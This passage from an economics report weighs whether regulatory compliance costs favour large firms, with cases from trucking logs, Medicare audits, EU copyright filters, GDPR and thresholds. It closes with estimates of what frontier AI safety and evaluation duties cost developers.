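The eight large carriers also compete with the small ones for freight. If the mandate moved some loads to the large carriers, they probably had more crashes because they drove more miles, and the study would understate how much safety worsened at small carriers.

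Later evidence on speeding is mixed. FreightWaves' *DOT* cites agency data in which the share of drivers with speeding violations rose from 4.45 percent in 2018 to 5.07 percent through 2023. It also cites a report in which "confounding factors" make the mandate's effect on safety hard to isolate. CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* quotes an industry source who saw speeding violations fall. He credits the tracking systems that carriers often buy with the logging device, because these systems let managers see how fast a truck is going. Both accounts could be right for different sizes of carrier, since a driver who owns the only truck has no manager watching.

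The drop in violations of the limits on hours is better established. In the 2019 article, the share of inspections that found an intentional violation by an independent driver fell from 10.6 percent before the mandate to 6.0 percent under strict enforcement. FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices* (2023) counts violations much more narrowly but covers drivers at carriers of all sizes. Its rate also fell by about 43 percent, from 1.19 percent of inspections in December 2017 to 0.68 percent since April 2018.

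These figures partly support the argument that automation helps honest firms. A trucker who obeyed the limits used to compete with others who drove longer and falsified their logs. Transport Topics' *ELDs Have Improved HOS Compliance in First Year Since Full Implementation* says that the mandate "leveled the playing field". But the violations were concentrated among small carriers, so much of the gain probably went to large carriers that had never falsified logs or had already stopped. None of these studies measured whether honest small carriers won more business.

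### Threats to quit

Many truckers said the mandate would drive them out of business. When FMCSA proposed the rule in 2014, as many as 71 percent of independent owner-operators told the trade magazine Overdrive that they would quit. By June 2017, 26 percent still said so, or 37 percent including those who would leave only if they couldn't find a truck old enough to be exempt. Ken Harper of DAT, a company that matches loads with trucks, wondered how much of this was bluster.

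Dills calculated that if a quarter of the 240,000 owner-operators actually quit, about 60,000 trucks would stop running, or 5 percent of the 1.2 million large trucks for hire. A loss that large would have been hard to miss, and it doesn't seem to have lasted. New carriers registered in record numbers during the freight boom of 2020 and 2021, so the mandate didn't close the industry to newcomers, though more might have entered without it. Closures are also hard to interpret, because a driver who gives up the business may keep driving the same truck for a larger carrier. Spot's *Effects of the ELD Mandate*, a freight broker's post about the study, lists whether the mandate raised the number of carrier failures as an open question.

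Even the threatened exodus would hardly have made trucking more concentrated. With the same fleet, a carrier with 10,000 trucks would have gone from 0.83 to 0.88 percent of the national total. Concentration could have changed more in local markets or specialized kinds of freight.

### Why small carriers got no exemption

The Small Business in Transportation Coalition, which says it has more than 8,000 members, asked FMCSA to exempt every carrier with fewer than 50 employees. It argued that the device only enforces a safety rule, so drivers who went back to paper logs would be just as safe. FMCSA refused in July 2019 and again in April 2020. In its second notice, published in the Federal Register, the agency said that the coalition had never estimated how many drivers and trucks the exemption would cover or explained how paper logs would achieve the same level of safety. Most public comments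 had supported the exemption.

By law, FMCSA can grant an exemption only if safety would probably be at least as high as under the rule, so a carrier's costs don't count. The coalition did argue that the devices cause reckless speeding, which fits what Scott and his colleagues found, but the agency wasn't persuaded.

An exemption this broad would also have removed most of the mandate's effect, since the large carriers were already using the devices. The Truckload Carriers Association, a trade group, opposed it. Some of its members may have wanted to keep costs on smaller rivals, or may have objected to competing with carriers that could still cheat. Another opponent of the exemption made the second argument, commenting that paper logs give their users "an upper hand".

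### Arguing with the safety score

Roadside violations and crashes count toward a carrier's federal safety record. A bad record can raise its insurance premiums and turn away customers who care about safety. Carriers can ask FMCSA to leave certain crashes out of the calculation by sending the police report and other evidence that they could not have prevented them. This program began as a pilot and became permanent in 2020.

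Scott and Balthrop found that small carriers almost never dispute their crashes. Those with one truck disputed 23 of 15,935, or about 0.1 percent, while carriers with more than 5,000 trucks disputed 763 of 8,291, or 9.2 percent, and won more often. Balthrop attributes this to owner-operators driving full-time and having no staff to challenge the findings. According to Lockridge, large firms look 25 percent safer than independent drivers if one counts only at-fault crashes, although this count predicts future crashes no better than the full one.

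Disputes are more clearly a regressive burden than the logging device, since preparing one takes about the same work for a carrier of any size. FMCSA could remove much of the small carriers' disadvantage by checking police reports without waiting for a carrier to ask.

### Medicare's hospital audits

Medicare, the US health insurance program for elderly and disabled people, pays hospitals a fixed amount based on the diagnosis for most inpatient stays. Short stays are especially profitable, and by 2011 officials worried that hospitals were admitting patients who didn't need to stay. Medicare therefore told four private firms, known as recovery audit contractors, to look for unnecessary admissions and take the money back. Each firm covers one region and keeps 9 to 12.5 percent of what it recovers.

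In the hospital audits, an algorithm flags suspicious claims. In 95 percent of cases, a nurse or other trained reviewer then asks the hospital for the patient's records and decides whether Medicare overpaid. In 2011, reviewers found nothing wrong in 57 percent of these cases, though the hospital still had to send the records. The hospital had to repay money in 37 percent, and Medicare had underpaid in the other 6 percent.

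In 2010, 59 percent of hospitals already had software that compares a patient's records with the insurer's rules and tells staff whether an admission is likely to count as necessary. Hospitals with the software lost fewer audits.

Shi (2023), in *Monitoring for Waste*, uses the borders between the four regions to measure the audits' effects. Some contractors audited far more than others, so hospitals a short drive apart faced very different audit rates. In 2011, one Oklahoma hospital had 1.4 percent of its recent admissions audited, while its neighbors across the Kansas border averaged 5.4 percent. Shi compares 510 hospitals within 100 miles of a border with their neighbors on the other side, before and after 2011. Because a contractor might target hospitals that were already changing, Shi predicts each hospital's audit rate from the rate at other hospitals in its state.

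Auditing an additional one percentage point of a hospital's admissions, an increase of nearly half, led it to admit about 2 percent fewer Medicare patients by 2012. Medicare saved $24 to $29 for each dollar it spent on audits, depending on whether one counts money it later returned to hospitals in a settlement. At the lower figure, 89 percent of the savings came from admissions that the audits deterred, and the rest came from money that contractors took back.

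Shi also tests whether the audits harmed patients, using a 2013 rule that made audits more likely for people who arrived at an emergency room just after midnight than for those who arrived just before. Hospitals admitted fewer of the after-midnight patients, but these patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days.

### What the audits cost hospitals

Hospitals spent $178 to $218 on administration for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. According to Shi's totals, hospitals had spent an average of about $455,000 each on the extra audits by 2015, about five times the $88,000 per hospital that Medicare spent. A study that counted only the government's spending would therefore miss most of the administrative cost.

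Shi describes the cost as mostly a one-time rise. Administrative spending was 1.5 percent higher in 2011, with little sign of an increase afterwards. This pattern fits spending on software and training better than it fits the work of answering auditors, which went on for years. Hospitals facing more audits were about 2 percentage points more likely to be installing or upgrading the checking software in 2012.

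The later estimates are too imprecise to rule out a lasting cost, though. They are 0.7 percent for 2012, 0.3 for 2013, 0.5 for 2014 and −0.1 for 2015, and none is statistically distinguishable from zero. Taken at face value, they imply that only about half of the total increase over the five years falls in 2011. The 2012 figure could plausibly be as high as 2 percent, more than the rise that Shi calls a spike.

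*Administrative Fragmentation in Health Care* (League and Shi, 2025) casts some doubt on the idea that simpler administration would cut these costs much. It studied a reform that gave hospitals fewer separate Medicare billing processes to deal with. The reform slightly reduced the share of claims that Medicare denied but did not change hospitals' administrative costs or their use of technology. Start-up investors expect savings if one national AI law replaces many state laws. That change would differ a lot from the Medicare reform, which merged billing offices within a single program, because state AI laws can impose different duties.

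### Small hospitals lost patients, not paperwork time

Auditors were more likely to target small and rural hospitals than others in the same region. Shi's appendix splits the results at the average number of beds. The table shows the estimated effect from 2011 to 2015 of auditing one more percent of a hospital's admissions.

| Effect on | Hospitals with fewer beds than average | Hospitals with more beds than average |
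|---|---|---|
| Medicare admissions | −3.6% | +0.6% |
| Medicare inpatient revenue | −2.6% | −0.7% |
| Administrative costs | +0.2% | +1.6% |
| Chance of installing checking software | +0.9 points | +2.2 points |

Only the difference in admissions is statistically significant, and none of the other gaps suggests that small hospitals spent proportionally more on administration. Administrative costs did rise significantly more at teaching and urban hospitals than at other hospitals.

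One explanation is that small hospitals had been admitting some patients unnecessarily and stopped. Another is that they couldn't afford to invest in better decisions or fight the auditors, so they gave up the revenue from any stay that might attract an audit. If so, a survey of compliance costs would find almost no burden on small hospitals, because it would miss the revenue they lost by turning patients away. It isn't clear from the data which explanation is right. The study of emergency rooms found no harm to patients overall, which fits the first explanation, but it covered only Florida and patients who arrived around midnight.

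The losses don't seem to have closed hospitals. Shi found that rural hospitals near the borders that had faced more audits were no more likely to close in later years. This is fairly weak evidence that audits are harmless, because few hospitals close in any one year, so a small effect would be hard to detect. Shi didn't test whether audits led small hospitals to sell themselves to larger chains, which would make the market more concentrated without any hospital closing.

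Hospitals also had a way to resist that truckers lacked. They appealed so many decisions that the backlog at one level of appeal reached 800,000 cases by mid-2014, and their national association sued Medicare. That year, Medicare paused most of the audits and offered to pay hospitals 68 percent of the disputed amounts if they dropped their appeals. The pause helped small hospitals as well as large ones. Admissions didn't clearly rebound when the audits stopped, perhaps because hospitals kept the software they had bought.

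### Copyright filters in the European Union

Under Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, a platform that makes money from large amounts of user uploads is liable for copyright infringement in them. To avoid liability for works it has no license for, the platform has to make its best efforts to get one, block works that copyright owners have identified to it, and take down any others they report and stop them from coming back. The platform has to check its users' uploads, and copyright owners can sue it if it does too little, whereas in tax and trucking the state checks a firm's own records.

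The article doesn't mention filters, but a large platform can hardly check every upload without one. YouTube had been running Content ID since 2007. The system compares uploads with a database of music and video supplied by copyright owners, and Google said in 2018 that it had spent more than $100 million on it.

Smaller platforms don't have to build their own Content ID, although its cost is often cited as proof that only giants can comply. Companies such as Audible Magic sell matching as a service. The European Commission's 2016 assessment of its proposal estimated that a small service could buy one from about €900 a month, or €10,800 a year. That would be 2.2 percent of a €500,000 turnover and 0.1 percent of a €10 million one. YouTube's $100 million, spread over the 11 years to 2018, is about $9 million a year, or 0.06 percent of its 2019 advertising revenue of $15 billion. The burden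 is therefore regressive, but much less so than a comparison with the full cost of Content ID would suggest.

The €900 is a starting price and leaves out some work that the law requires. A music-matching service won't recognize photographs or text. Article 17 also gives users the right to dispute a block and have a person review it. YouTube reported that users disputed fewer than 1 percent of Content ID's claims in the first half of 2021, and that 60 percent of those disputes ended in the user's favor. The cost of reviewing disputes grows with the number of uploads, but a small platform may need to train its first reviewer before it has enough disputes to fill a working day.

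The cheapest filters may also fall short of the legal standard. In April 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld Article 17 but said that platforms can't use filters that fail to distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads. Matching software can detect a song in a video but has trouble recognizing a parody or a quotation, which the law allows. A large platform can pay for better software and more reviewers. A small one might block too much and annoy its users, or block too little and risk a lawsuit.

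### The lighter regime for young platforms

Lawmakers wrote a partial exemption into the article for services that have been available in the EU for less than three years and have a yearly turnover below €10 million. Those with more than 5 million visitors a month have an extra duty.

| Service | Seek licenses | Remove reported works | Stop reported works from returning | Block identified works in advance |
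|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young and small, up to 5 million monthly visitors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Young and small, more than 5 million monthly visitors | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| All other platforms covered | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The exemption leaves in place the duty to seek licenses, which may be the hardest part for a start-up. Negotiating with a record company takes lawyers and time, whatever the platform's size. A platform also loses the exemption after three years, even if it is still tiny. It can then rely only on a general rule that its duties must be proportionate, taking into account its size and the cost of suitable tools. A small platform can use this rule to defend itself in court, but can't tell from it in advance what it has to buy. Germany's version of the law is clearer, because it presumes that services with a turnover of up to €1 million don't have to block works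 in advance, unless someone shows otherwise.

It is hard to tell whether Article 17 has pushed small platforms out of the market. EU countries had until June 2021 to put it into national law, but many were late, and Poland finished only in 2024. Comparing countries that adopted it early with those that adopted it late may not reveal its effect, because a platform may apply the same filter throughout the EU once one large country requires it. The data would also miss any platform that decided not to allow uploads. American companies already ran the largest upload platforms in Europe before 2019, so their dominance today isn't evidence of the directive's effect.

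YouTube campaigned publicly against the article in 2018, although it already had the most developed filter. If YouTube expected the rule to protect it from smaller rivals, it had a reason to support it. But the article also made YouTube liable for works its filter missed and gave the music companies it negotiates with more bargaining power. These effects may have mattered more to YouTube than any advantage over smaller platforms.

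## Whether compliance costs make markets more concentrated

One mandate is usually too small to change who dominates an industry, but firms must obey many rules at once. As Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018) explain in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, the economist Mancur Olson thought that interest groups slowly win one rule after another. Each rule might pass a cost-benefit test, yet together they could make it much harder for new firms to displace old ones. Testing this idea requires a measure of the total burden, and researchers have built several that lead to different conclusions about who bears the cost and whether large firms gain.

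### Inferring compliance work from job data

Companies rarely record what they spend on complying with rules. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic estimate it from what employees do. They searched 19,636 task descriptions in a government database of occupations for words such as "regulation" and "statutes", removed false matches such as computer "codes", and were left with 829 tasks. They then scored each occupation by how much of its work involves regulation. Compliance officers scored highest, at 34.3 percent, and their other listed tasks include repairing equipment.

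The researchers applied these scores to wage data from a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of about 1.2 million workplaces:

**compliance share = sum of (occupation's score × wages paid to that occupation) / total wages**

For example, if a firm pays 70,000 to a compliance officer and 630,000 to staff whose jobs involve no regulation, its share is 0.343 × 70,000 / 700,000, or 3.4 percent.

The estimate for the average firm is 1.34 percent under a narrow definition of compliance work and 3.33 percent under a broad one that includes tax. Nationally, compliance cost between $79 billion and $239 billion in 2014, or up to $289 billion with equipment. The measure seems to track real changes in regulation. The compliance share rose sharply at credit card issuers after a 2009 law limited their fees, but stayed flat at similar lenders. In oil and gas extraction, it fell after Congress loosened environmental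 rules in 2005 and rose again after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010.

The Kenan Institute's *Up to Code* reports Joseph Kalmenovitz's estimate that federal paperwork took the equivalent of 3.2 percent of working hours in an average year from 1980 to 2020. That is close to the broad figure from job data, but it leaves out state rules and compliance work other than paperwork.

### Why mid-sized firms spend the largest share

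According to the published version of the Trebbi study, the compliance share at firms with around 500 employees is about 47 percent higher than at the smallest firms and 18 percent higher than at the largest. The study considers three possible reasons: fixed costs, lighter rules for small firms, and weaker enforcement against them.

Fixed costs can explain the fall above 500 employees, because large firms can afford full-time specialists. Specialists do almost three times as large a share of compliance work in firms with 5,000 employees as in firms with 50.

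The low share at small firms is harder to explain, because the law might exempt them or they might expect no inspector to come. To tell these explanations apart, Trebbi and his coauthors tracked changes in rules and staffing at 12 federal agencies. They measured the change in rules as the hours each agency estimated firms would need to comply with its new rules, minus the hours saved by repealed ones. They measured staffing as the number of people the agency employed on regulatory work. Some compliance tasks grew mainly when an agency added rules, and others grew mainly when it added staff.

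Firms with about 500 employees spend 0.57 percentage points more of their wages on compliance than the smallest firms do. Tasks that respond to new rules account for 0.55 of the 0.57 points, while tasks that respond to enforcement take up about the same share of wages at firms of every size. The researchers conclude that small firms spend less on compliance mainly because lawmakers exempt them. But the data end in 2014, and measuring enforcement by counting agency staff would miss software that checks every firm's filings at once, which could raise costs for small firms that inspectors used to overlook.

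These results complicate but don't refute the claim that small firms bear the heaviest burden. A single rule can be hardest on the smallest firms it covers, as e-reporting was in Pakistan, even if exemptions from other rules keep their total burden light. A firm with 500 workers has to obey most of the rules that apply to a very large firm, without as large a compliance department.

The study probably also understates what small firms spend, because it excludes the cost of outside lawyers and accountants. Industry surveys put this at only 2.8 percent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 percent in manufacturing, but the share is presumably higher at firms too small to employ their own. To check whether workers in small firms do more compliance work than their job titles suggest, the researchers examined 14 million job advertisements. For the same occupation, mid-sized firms asked for more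 compliance skills than small or large ones did. However, job advertisements don't capture compliance work that owners do themselves.

The study also doesn't separately measure the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems. That cost matters most to a firm that hasn't opened yet, so we can learn about existing firms from the hump at 500 employees, but very little about entry.

### Singla's estimate

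*Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (Singla, 2023) estimates how much regulation has contributed to concentration. American agencies have to estimate the cost of major rules, generally those with a yearly effect on the economy of at least $100 million. Singla collected 3,035 of these rules from 1970 to 2018. Only 400 had an exact cost figure that was easy to extract, so Singla trained software on those to find the costs in the others. A second program matched the rules to industries. By 2018, the rules issued since 1970 cost almost $1 trillion a year, or 5 percent of GDP, and environmental rules made up the largest part.

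Singla then compared workplaces of different sizes in the same state, industry and year. When an industry's regulatory costs doubled, employment fell about 1.5 percent at small workplaces and rose 1.4 percent at large ones. It fell at workplaces with fewer than 100 employees and rose at those with more than 1,000, with no clear change in between. Industries became more concentrated as costs for small firms rose relative to costs for large ones.

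New technology might change an industry and prompt regulation at the same time. To check for this, Singla looked at rules that agencies proposed but never adopted, and found that they had no effect on concentration.

The paper's best-known result is that regulation explains 31 to 37 percent of the rise in concentration and markups (how far prices exceed the cost of making one more unit). Singla multiplied the estimated effect of regulatory costs by their increase between the first and last five years of the data, then divided by the actual rise in concentration or markups. For example, if the predicted rise was 3 points and the actual rise was 9, regulation would explain a third. The calculation assumes that effects estimated from year-to-year changes add up in the same way over several decades.

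The cost data are also weaker than they look. Singla divided the cost of each rule equally among the workplaces it covers, so a shop with 10 workers is assigned the same cost as a factory with 1,000. Singla reports average costs of $9,093 per employee for small firms and $5,246 for large firms, but this gap comes at least partly from the equal split. Singla argues that treating all costs as fixed in this way makes the estimated effects smaller, if anything. The costs are also agencies' forecasts, which may differ from what firms spent.

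Singla's data leave out the rules that software most often checks. They exclude financial regulation, licensing, and everything issued by the Treasury, which oversees federal taxes. The estimate therefore mostly covers equipment and paperwork for environmental and safety rules.

The finding on markups is less certain than the one on concentration. Singla found that when regulatory costs doubled, markups at the largest tenth of firms rose 3.8 percent relative to firms below the median. That fits the theory of raising rivals' costs, but economists disagree about whether large firms have higher markups. Mertens and Mottironi (2025), in *Do larger firms exert more market power?*, combined company accounts with data on product prices and found lower markups at larger firms, which offset this by paying workers less relative to what they produce. Miller, in *Rising Market Power*, notes that economy-wide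 estimates from accounting data give less insight into particular markets and why markups change there.

### Why other studies find little effect

Goldschlag and Tabarrok tested whether federal regulation explains the decline in new American businesses and found no significant link between regulation and rates of business formation, job creation or job loss. New workplaces fell from 13.7 percent of all workplaces in 1980 to 11.7 percent just before the 2008 recession, but the decline was about as strong in lightly regulated industries as in heavily regulated ones. The economists measured regulation with RegData, a database that counts words such as "must" and "prohibited" in federal rules and uses machine learning to estimate which industries each passage affects. By this measure, waste management is more than ten times as regulated as courier services.

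An earlier study by James Bailey and Diana Thomas used the same database and found that 10 percent more regulation was associated with 0.5 percent fewer new firms and 0.9 percent less hiring. Chambers, McLaughlin and Sherouse (2020), in *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Dynamism*, reran both analyses on the same data and found that the results differed because Bailey and Thomas counted new firms, while Goldschlag and Tabarrok divided new workplaces by the number that already existed.

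Suppose an industry with 1,000 firms gains 100 new ones a year, and regulation reduces both numbers by 10 percent. The industry then has 900 firms and gains 90 a year, so the start-up rate is still 10 percent. Regulation could therefore make an industry smaller without changing how quickly new firms replace old ones.

Chambers and colleagues also found that more regulation went with lower start-up rates once they let the effect vary across industries and years. This flexibility can help a model fit the data better, but it also gives researchers more ways to find a link. McLaughlin helped create RegData.

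Even if Bailey and Thomas are right, the effect is modest. Their estimate implies that doubling the amount of regulation would be associated with about 3 percent fewer new firms.

| Researchers | How they measure regulation | What they compare | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trebbi and his coauthors | Wages paid for compliance tasks | Firms of different sizes | Share of wages peaks at about 500 employees |
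| Singla | Agencies' cost estimates for major rules | Small and large workplaces in one industry | Small ones shrink, large ones grow |
| Goldschlag and Tabarrok | Count of restrictive words | Start-up and job turnover rates across industries | No significant link |
| Bailey and Thomas | Count of restrictive words | Numbers of new firms and hires across industries | Slightly fewer of both |

Singla found that a rule's length doesn't predict how much it costs. Trebbi and his coauthors point out that RegData showed more regulation of oil and gas after the 2005 law exempted the industry from environmental rules, because the text of an exemption adds words too. Measurement errors like this make a real effect harder to detect. An industry-wide average can also hide effects that cancel out, for instance if small firms cut jobs while large ones add them. On the blog Economist Writing Every Day,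 Bailey called Singla's work "a much better version" of his paper with Thomas.

None of these objections shows that Singla's figure of 31 to 37 percent is right. Goldschlag and Tabarrok studied how quickly firms come and go, but an industry can become more concentrated while its start-up rate stays the same, so regulation could have helped large firms grow without causing the decline in start-ups. Luca Macedoni and Ariel Weinberger, writing in ProMarket, also found that more heavily regulated industries lose more small firms and tend to become more concentrated over time, but they say this doesn't prove regulation is the cause.

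### What happened when the GDPR took effect

The closest digital case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect on May 25, 2018. It limits how companies collect and use personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. National regulators enforce its general requirements case by case, often after a complaint, and no government software checks firms for compliance. The GDPR therefore offers evidence of how a costly rule can affect small firms in a digital market, but not of the effects of automated enforcement.

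Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, audience measurement, video hosting and other services. A visitor's browser also contacts these vendors, so software can record which ones a site uses. They repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018 while appearing to be a visitor in France. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares and runs from near 0, when there are many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly.

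| | Before the GDPR | Change after one week | Change by end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | 14.5 | −14.4% | +0.3% |
| Concentration, all vendors | 146 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising vendors per website | 4.4 | −24.1% | −6.3% |
| Concentration, advertising vendors | 348 | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Websites mostly dropped the smaller vendors. When a site that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor dropped one of them, it kept Google 98.9 percent of the time. Google and Facebook account for the whole increase in concentration, and concentration among the other vendors fell slightly.

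This differs from the usual fixed-cost explanation because the small vendors lost business through their customers' choices. A website that shares data with a vendor takes on some legal risk, and it may trust a large vendor more or find a large vendor's product harder to replace. A law could exempt small vendors from every duty and still have this effect if their customers remained liable.

The increase in concentration was mostly temporary, which may be because enforcement was weak. Regulators fined no one in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have gone back to their old vendors once they saw that the risk was low. If so, stricter enforcement could have made the increase last. Advertising, which regulators criticized most, was the large category where concentration stayed higher.

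The law covers foreign websites that target Europeans, so the researchers have no clean comparison group and put more weight on the sudden drop in the first week than on the later figures. Vendor use had been growing about 6 percent a year, so it was still below trend when it returned to its old level. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the version published in *Management Science*, keeps the main results. A separate study that scanned websites from the United States also found that concentration rose and that Google played a dominant role.

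*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a much larger effect on the number of products. The study followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2 percent.

The missing new apps probably matter more for competition than the ones that closed. The developer of an existing app knows how much it earns, so the apps that close tend to be those with few users. A developer planning a new app has to guess, so a higher cost also stops some apps that would have become popular. Consistent with this explanation, NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 percent. Using a model of the app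 market, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce both app use and the value consumers get from apps by about a third.

In a 2019 survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the GDPR's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. Paperwork was only part of the reason, because the GDPR also made it harder to sell targeted advertising. Of the developers who relied on advertising, 38 percent reported lower revenue. A small developer could therefore lose revenue even if its compliance work cost nothing.

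The apps, like the websites, lack a good comparison group, so these estimates include the effect of anything else that changed around May 2018, such as Google's own rules for its store. The survey strongly suggests that the GDPR had some effect, but one in seven developers removing an app is much less than a third of all apps disappearing. The survey reached only developers who had stayed in business, which may explain some of this gap.

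### Firms that stop growing below a threshold

Exempting small firms from these costs can also hold back their growth. Suppose that duties costing 20,000 a year start at 50 employees and that each employee adds 2,000 to profit. A firm with 49 employees earns 98,000. If it hires one more, its profit drops to 80,000, and it needs 59 employees to get back to 98,000. Economists look for this effect by measuring how many firms bunch just below a threshold. Trebbi and his coauthors note that in Europe such rules seem to leave too many small firms and too few mid-sized ones.

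In France, many labor laws start to apply at 50 employees, and many firms have 49 or slightly fewer. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen estimated in 2016 that these laws cost the country 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could adjust freely. Workers lose the most in their model, while small firms gain because they avoid the costs and can hire more cheaply.

The effect in Italy is much smaller. Rules against dismissing workers become stricter there above 15 employees, and Schivardi and Torrini (2008) found that firms just below that threshold were about 2 percentage points less likely to grow. They calculated that removing the threshold effect would raise average firm size by less than 1 percent.

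Many disclosure and audit rules for US listed companies apply only when the shares held by outside investors are worth more than a set amount. Ewens, Xiao and Xu found companies bunching below several of these thresholds. The growth a company gives up to avoid a rule shows roughly how much it expects the rule to cost, and the researchers used this to estimate that the rules cost the median listed company about 4 percent of its market value.

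Bunching shows that a rule is costly, but it is weak evidence about concentration. A firm that expects to reach 500 employees has little reason to stop at 49, so most firms that stay below the threshold probably wouldn't have become serious rivals to the market leaders. A threshold could do more harm if it were close to the size at which firms start to compete with the leaders, as could happen with AI developers. Ewens, Xiao and Xu found that regulatory costs explain only a small part of the decline in the number of US listed companies.

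## What safety and evaluation duties cost AI developers

A threshold does little harm if the duties that apply above it are cheap. Estimates of what AI duties cost range from less than a tenth of a percent of a project's budget to 17 percent or more. Much of the gap comes from the kinds of companies researchers considered. A few companies train frontier models, while thousands of businesses build hiring tools or medical software, often on someone else's model.

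### What a frontier developer has to do

Most current duties on frontier AI developers come from California's SB 53, a safety law, and the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how makers of general AI models can comply with the AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarizes both for staff at AI companies. The last column of the table is inferred from the kind of work involved.

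| Duty | What it involves | How the cost behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | Publish how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risks, and follow it | Mostly fixed |
| Model evaluations | Test for help with weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control | Repeats with each new model and grows with its abilities |
| Outside testing | Give independent evaluators access, documents, computing power and time | Repeats with each new model and grows with its abilities |
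| Documentation | Send California regular summaries of risks from internal use; keep EU incident records for five years | Mostly fixed |
| Incident reports | Investigate serious incidents and report them by a deadline | Fixed for the staff on call, then grows with the number of users |
| Security | Protect the model's weights from outside thieves, insiders and the model itself | Partly fixed, but grows as the model becomes more worth stealing |

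A developer that releases six models a year can use one framework for all of them but has to test each one. The Code reduces this testing burden by not requiring an outside evaluator for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer".

A developer may have to report the same serious incident under several laws with different deadlines. California allows 15 days for most reports, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The EU's deadlines run from two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and a New York law that takes effect in January 2027 allows 72 hours. Each set of rules has its own definitions, so a company covered by all of them has to set up its reporting process more than once.

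### An estimate from 2023

In December 2023, EU lawmakers were still negotiating what the AI Act should require of general AI models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of the strictest proposal then under discussion, Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft. The nonprofit wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to find a low cost, but it chose several assumptions that raised its estimate.

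The estimate assumed that a developer of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would need five extra people for three months to run its own evaluations: two researchers paid about €425,000 a year each, and three legal and operations staff paid €200,000 each. This work would take a third longer with each tenfold increase in training compute. Outside evaluators would charge $3,000 a day and work ten days for most models, or 30 days for one trained with 10^26 FLOP. The estimate also allowed for repeating failed evaluations, with a 10 percent chance of this for the smallest model and 90 percent for the largest. Documentation and a quality management system, meaning written procedures for checking the company's own work, would cost a flat €360,000.

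| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €362,500 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality system | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total compliance cost | €0.82 million | €0.98 million | €1.41 million |
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €234 million | €1,993 million |
| Compliance as share of investment | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

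Investment in the largest model is about 33 times that in the smallest, but the compliance cost is only 1.7 times as high. At that rate, each doubling of investment raises the compliance cost by about 11 percent. The burden is regressive even among these developers, but it is small for all of them.

For a developer that spends €6 million on a model, the €0.82 million bill would be about 12 percent of the total, counting compliance as part of the total as The Future Society does. That is nine times the share at 10^24 FLOP. Some of the evaluation work might be unnecessary for the €6 million model, but the €360,000 for documentation alone would still be almost 6 percent. The high share for smaller developers is the main reason a threshold matters for safety duties.

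Few developers of capable models really spend so little. DeepSeek-V3 became famous as a $6 million model, but Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) point out in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that this figure leaves out the cost of training a stronger DeepSeek model whose outputs helped train V3. They also recommend letting developers leave out safety work when they add up spending to see whether a law covers them. Otherwise a company could cross a threshold by testing its model more thoroughly.

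The Future Society's investment figures probably understate the relative cost of compliance, particularly for the smallest model. They include the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for its next model. They also include a year's pay for half of OpenAI's 2022 staff, which makes up about two thirds of the €61 million investment. A developer that had a quarter of that payroll and spread the cost of its chips over four such models would invest about €15 million in each, and compliance would be about 5 percent of that.

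### Whether five people for three months is enough

The rules that took effect differ from Article 28b, which did not require developers to report incidents. The estimate left out the cost of both incident reporting and security. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. A team of three working for those 20 days would put in 60 days of work, six times what The Future Society assumed for most models. The Code also says that evaluators may need to see a model's internal workings or use a version with few safeguards, which the developer's engineers have to arrange.

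Outside testing may also cost more per day. In 2023, academics and nonprofits did most of it, and The Future Society warned that their costs did not reflect market prices. *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025), a price list from the British certification company BSI, gives some idea of commercial prices. BSI charges €2,390 a day to review a company's quality system, close to the $3,000 that The Future Society assumed. It charges €4,356 a day to review an AI system's documentation, data and model, or €10,925 for a "dedicated" review with more predictable scheduling. These prices are for high-risk systems such as AI in medical devices. Testing whether a frontier model could help build a weapon takes rarer skills and might cost more.

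Developers publish little about what they spend on safety testing, so the estimate is uncertain. To help judge how large an error would change the conclusion, the table compares the estimate with a hypothetical bill 15 times as large.

| | The Future Society, 10^26 FLOP | Much heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | 5 people for about 5 months: €0.64 million | 50 people for a year: €14.5 million |
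| Outside evaluation | 30 days, probably done twice: €0.41 million | 300 days at €10,925: €3.3 million |
| Documentation and quality system | €0.36 million | €3.6 million |
| Total | €1.41 million | €21.4 million |
| Share of a €1,993 million investment | 0.07% | 1.1% |
| Share of a €61 million investment | 2.3% | 26% |

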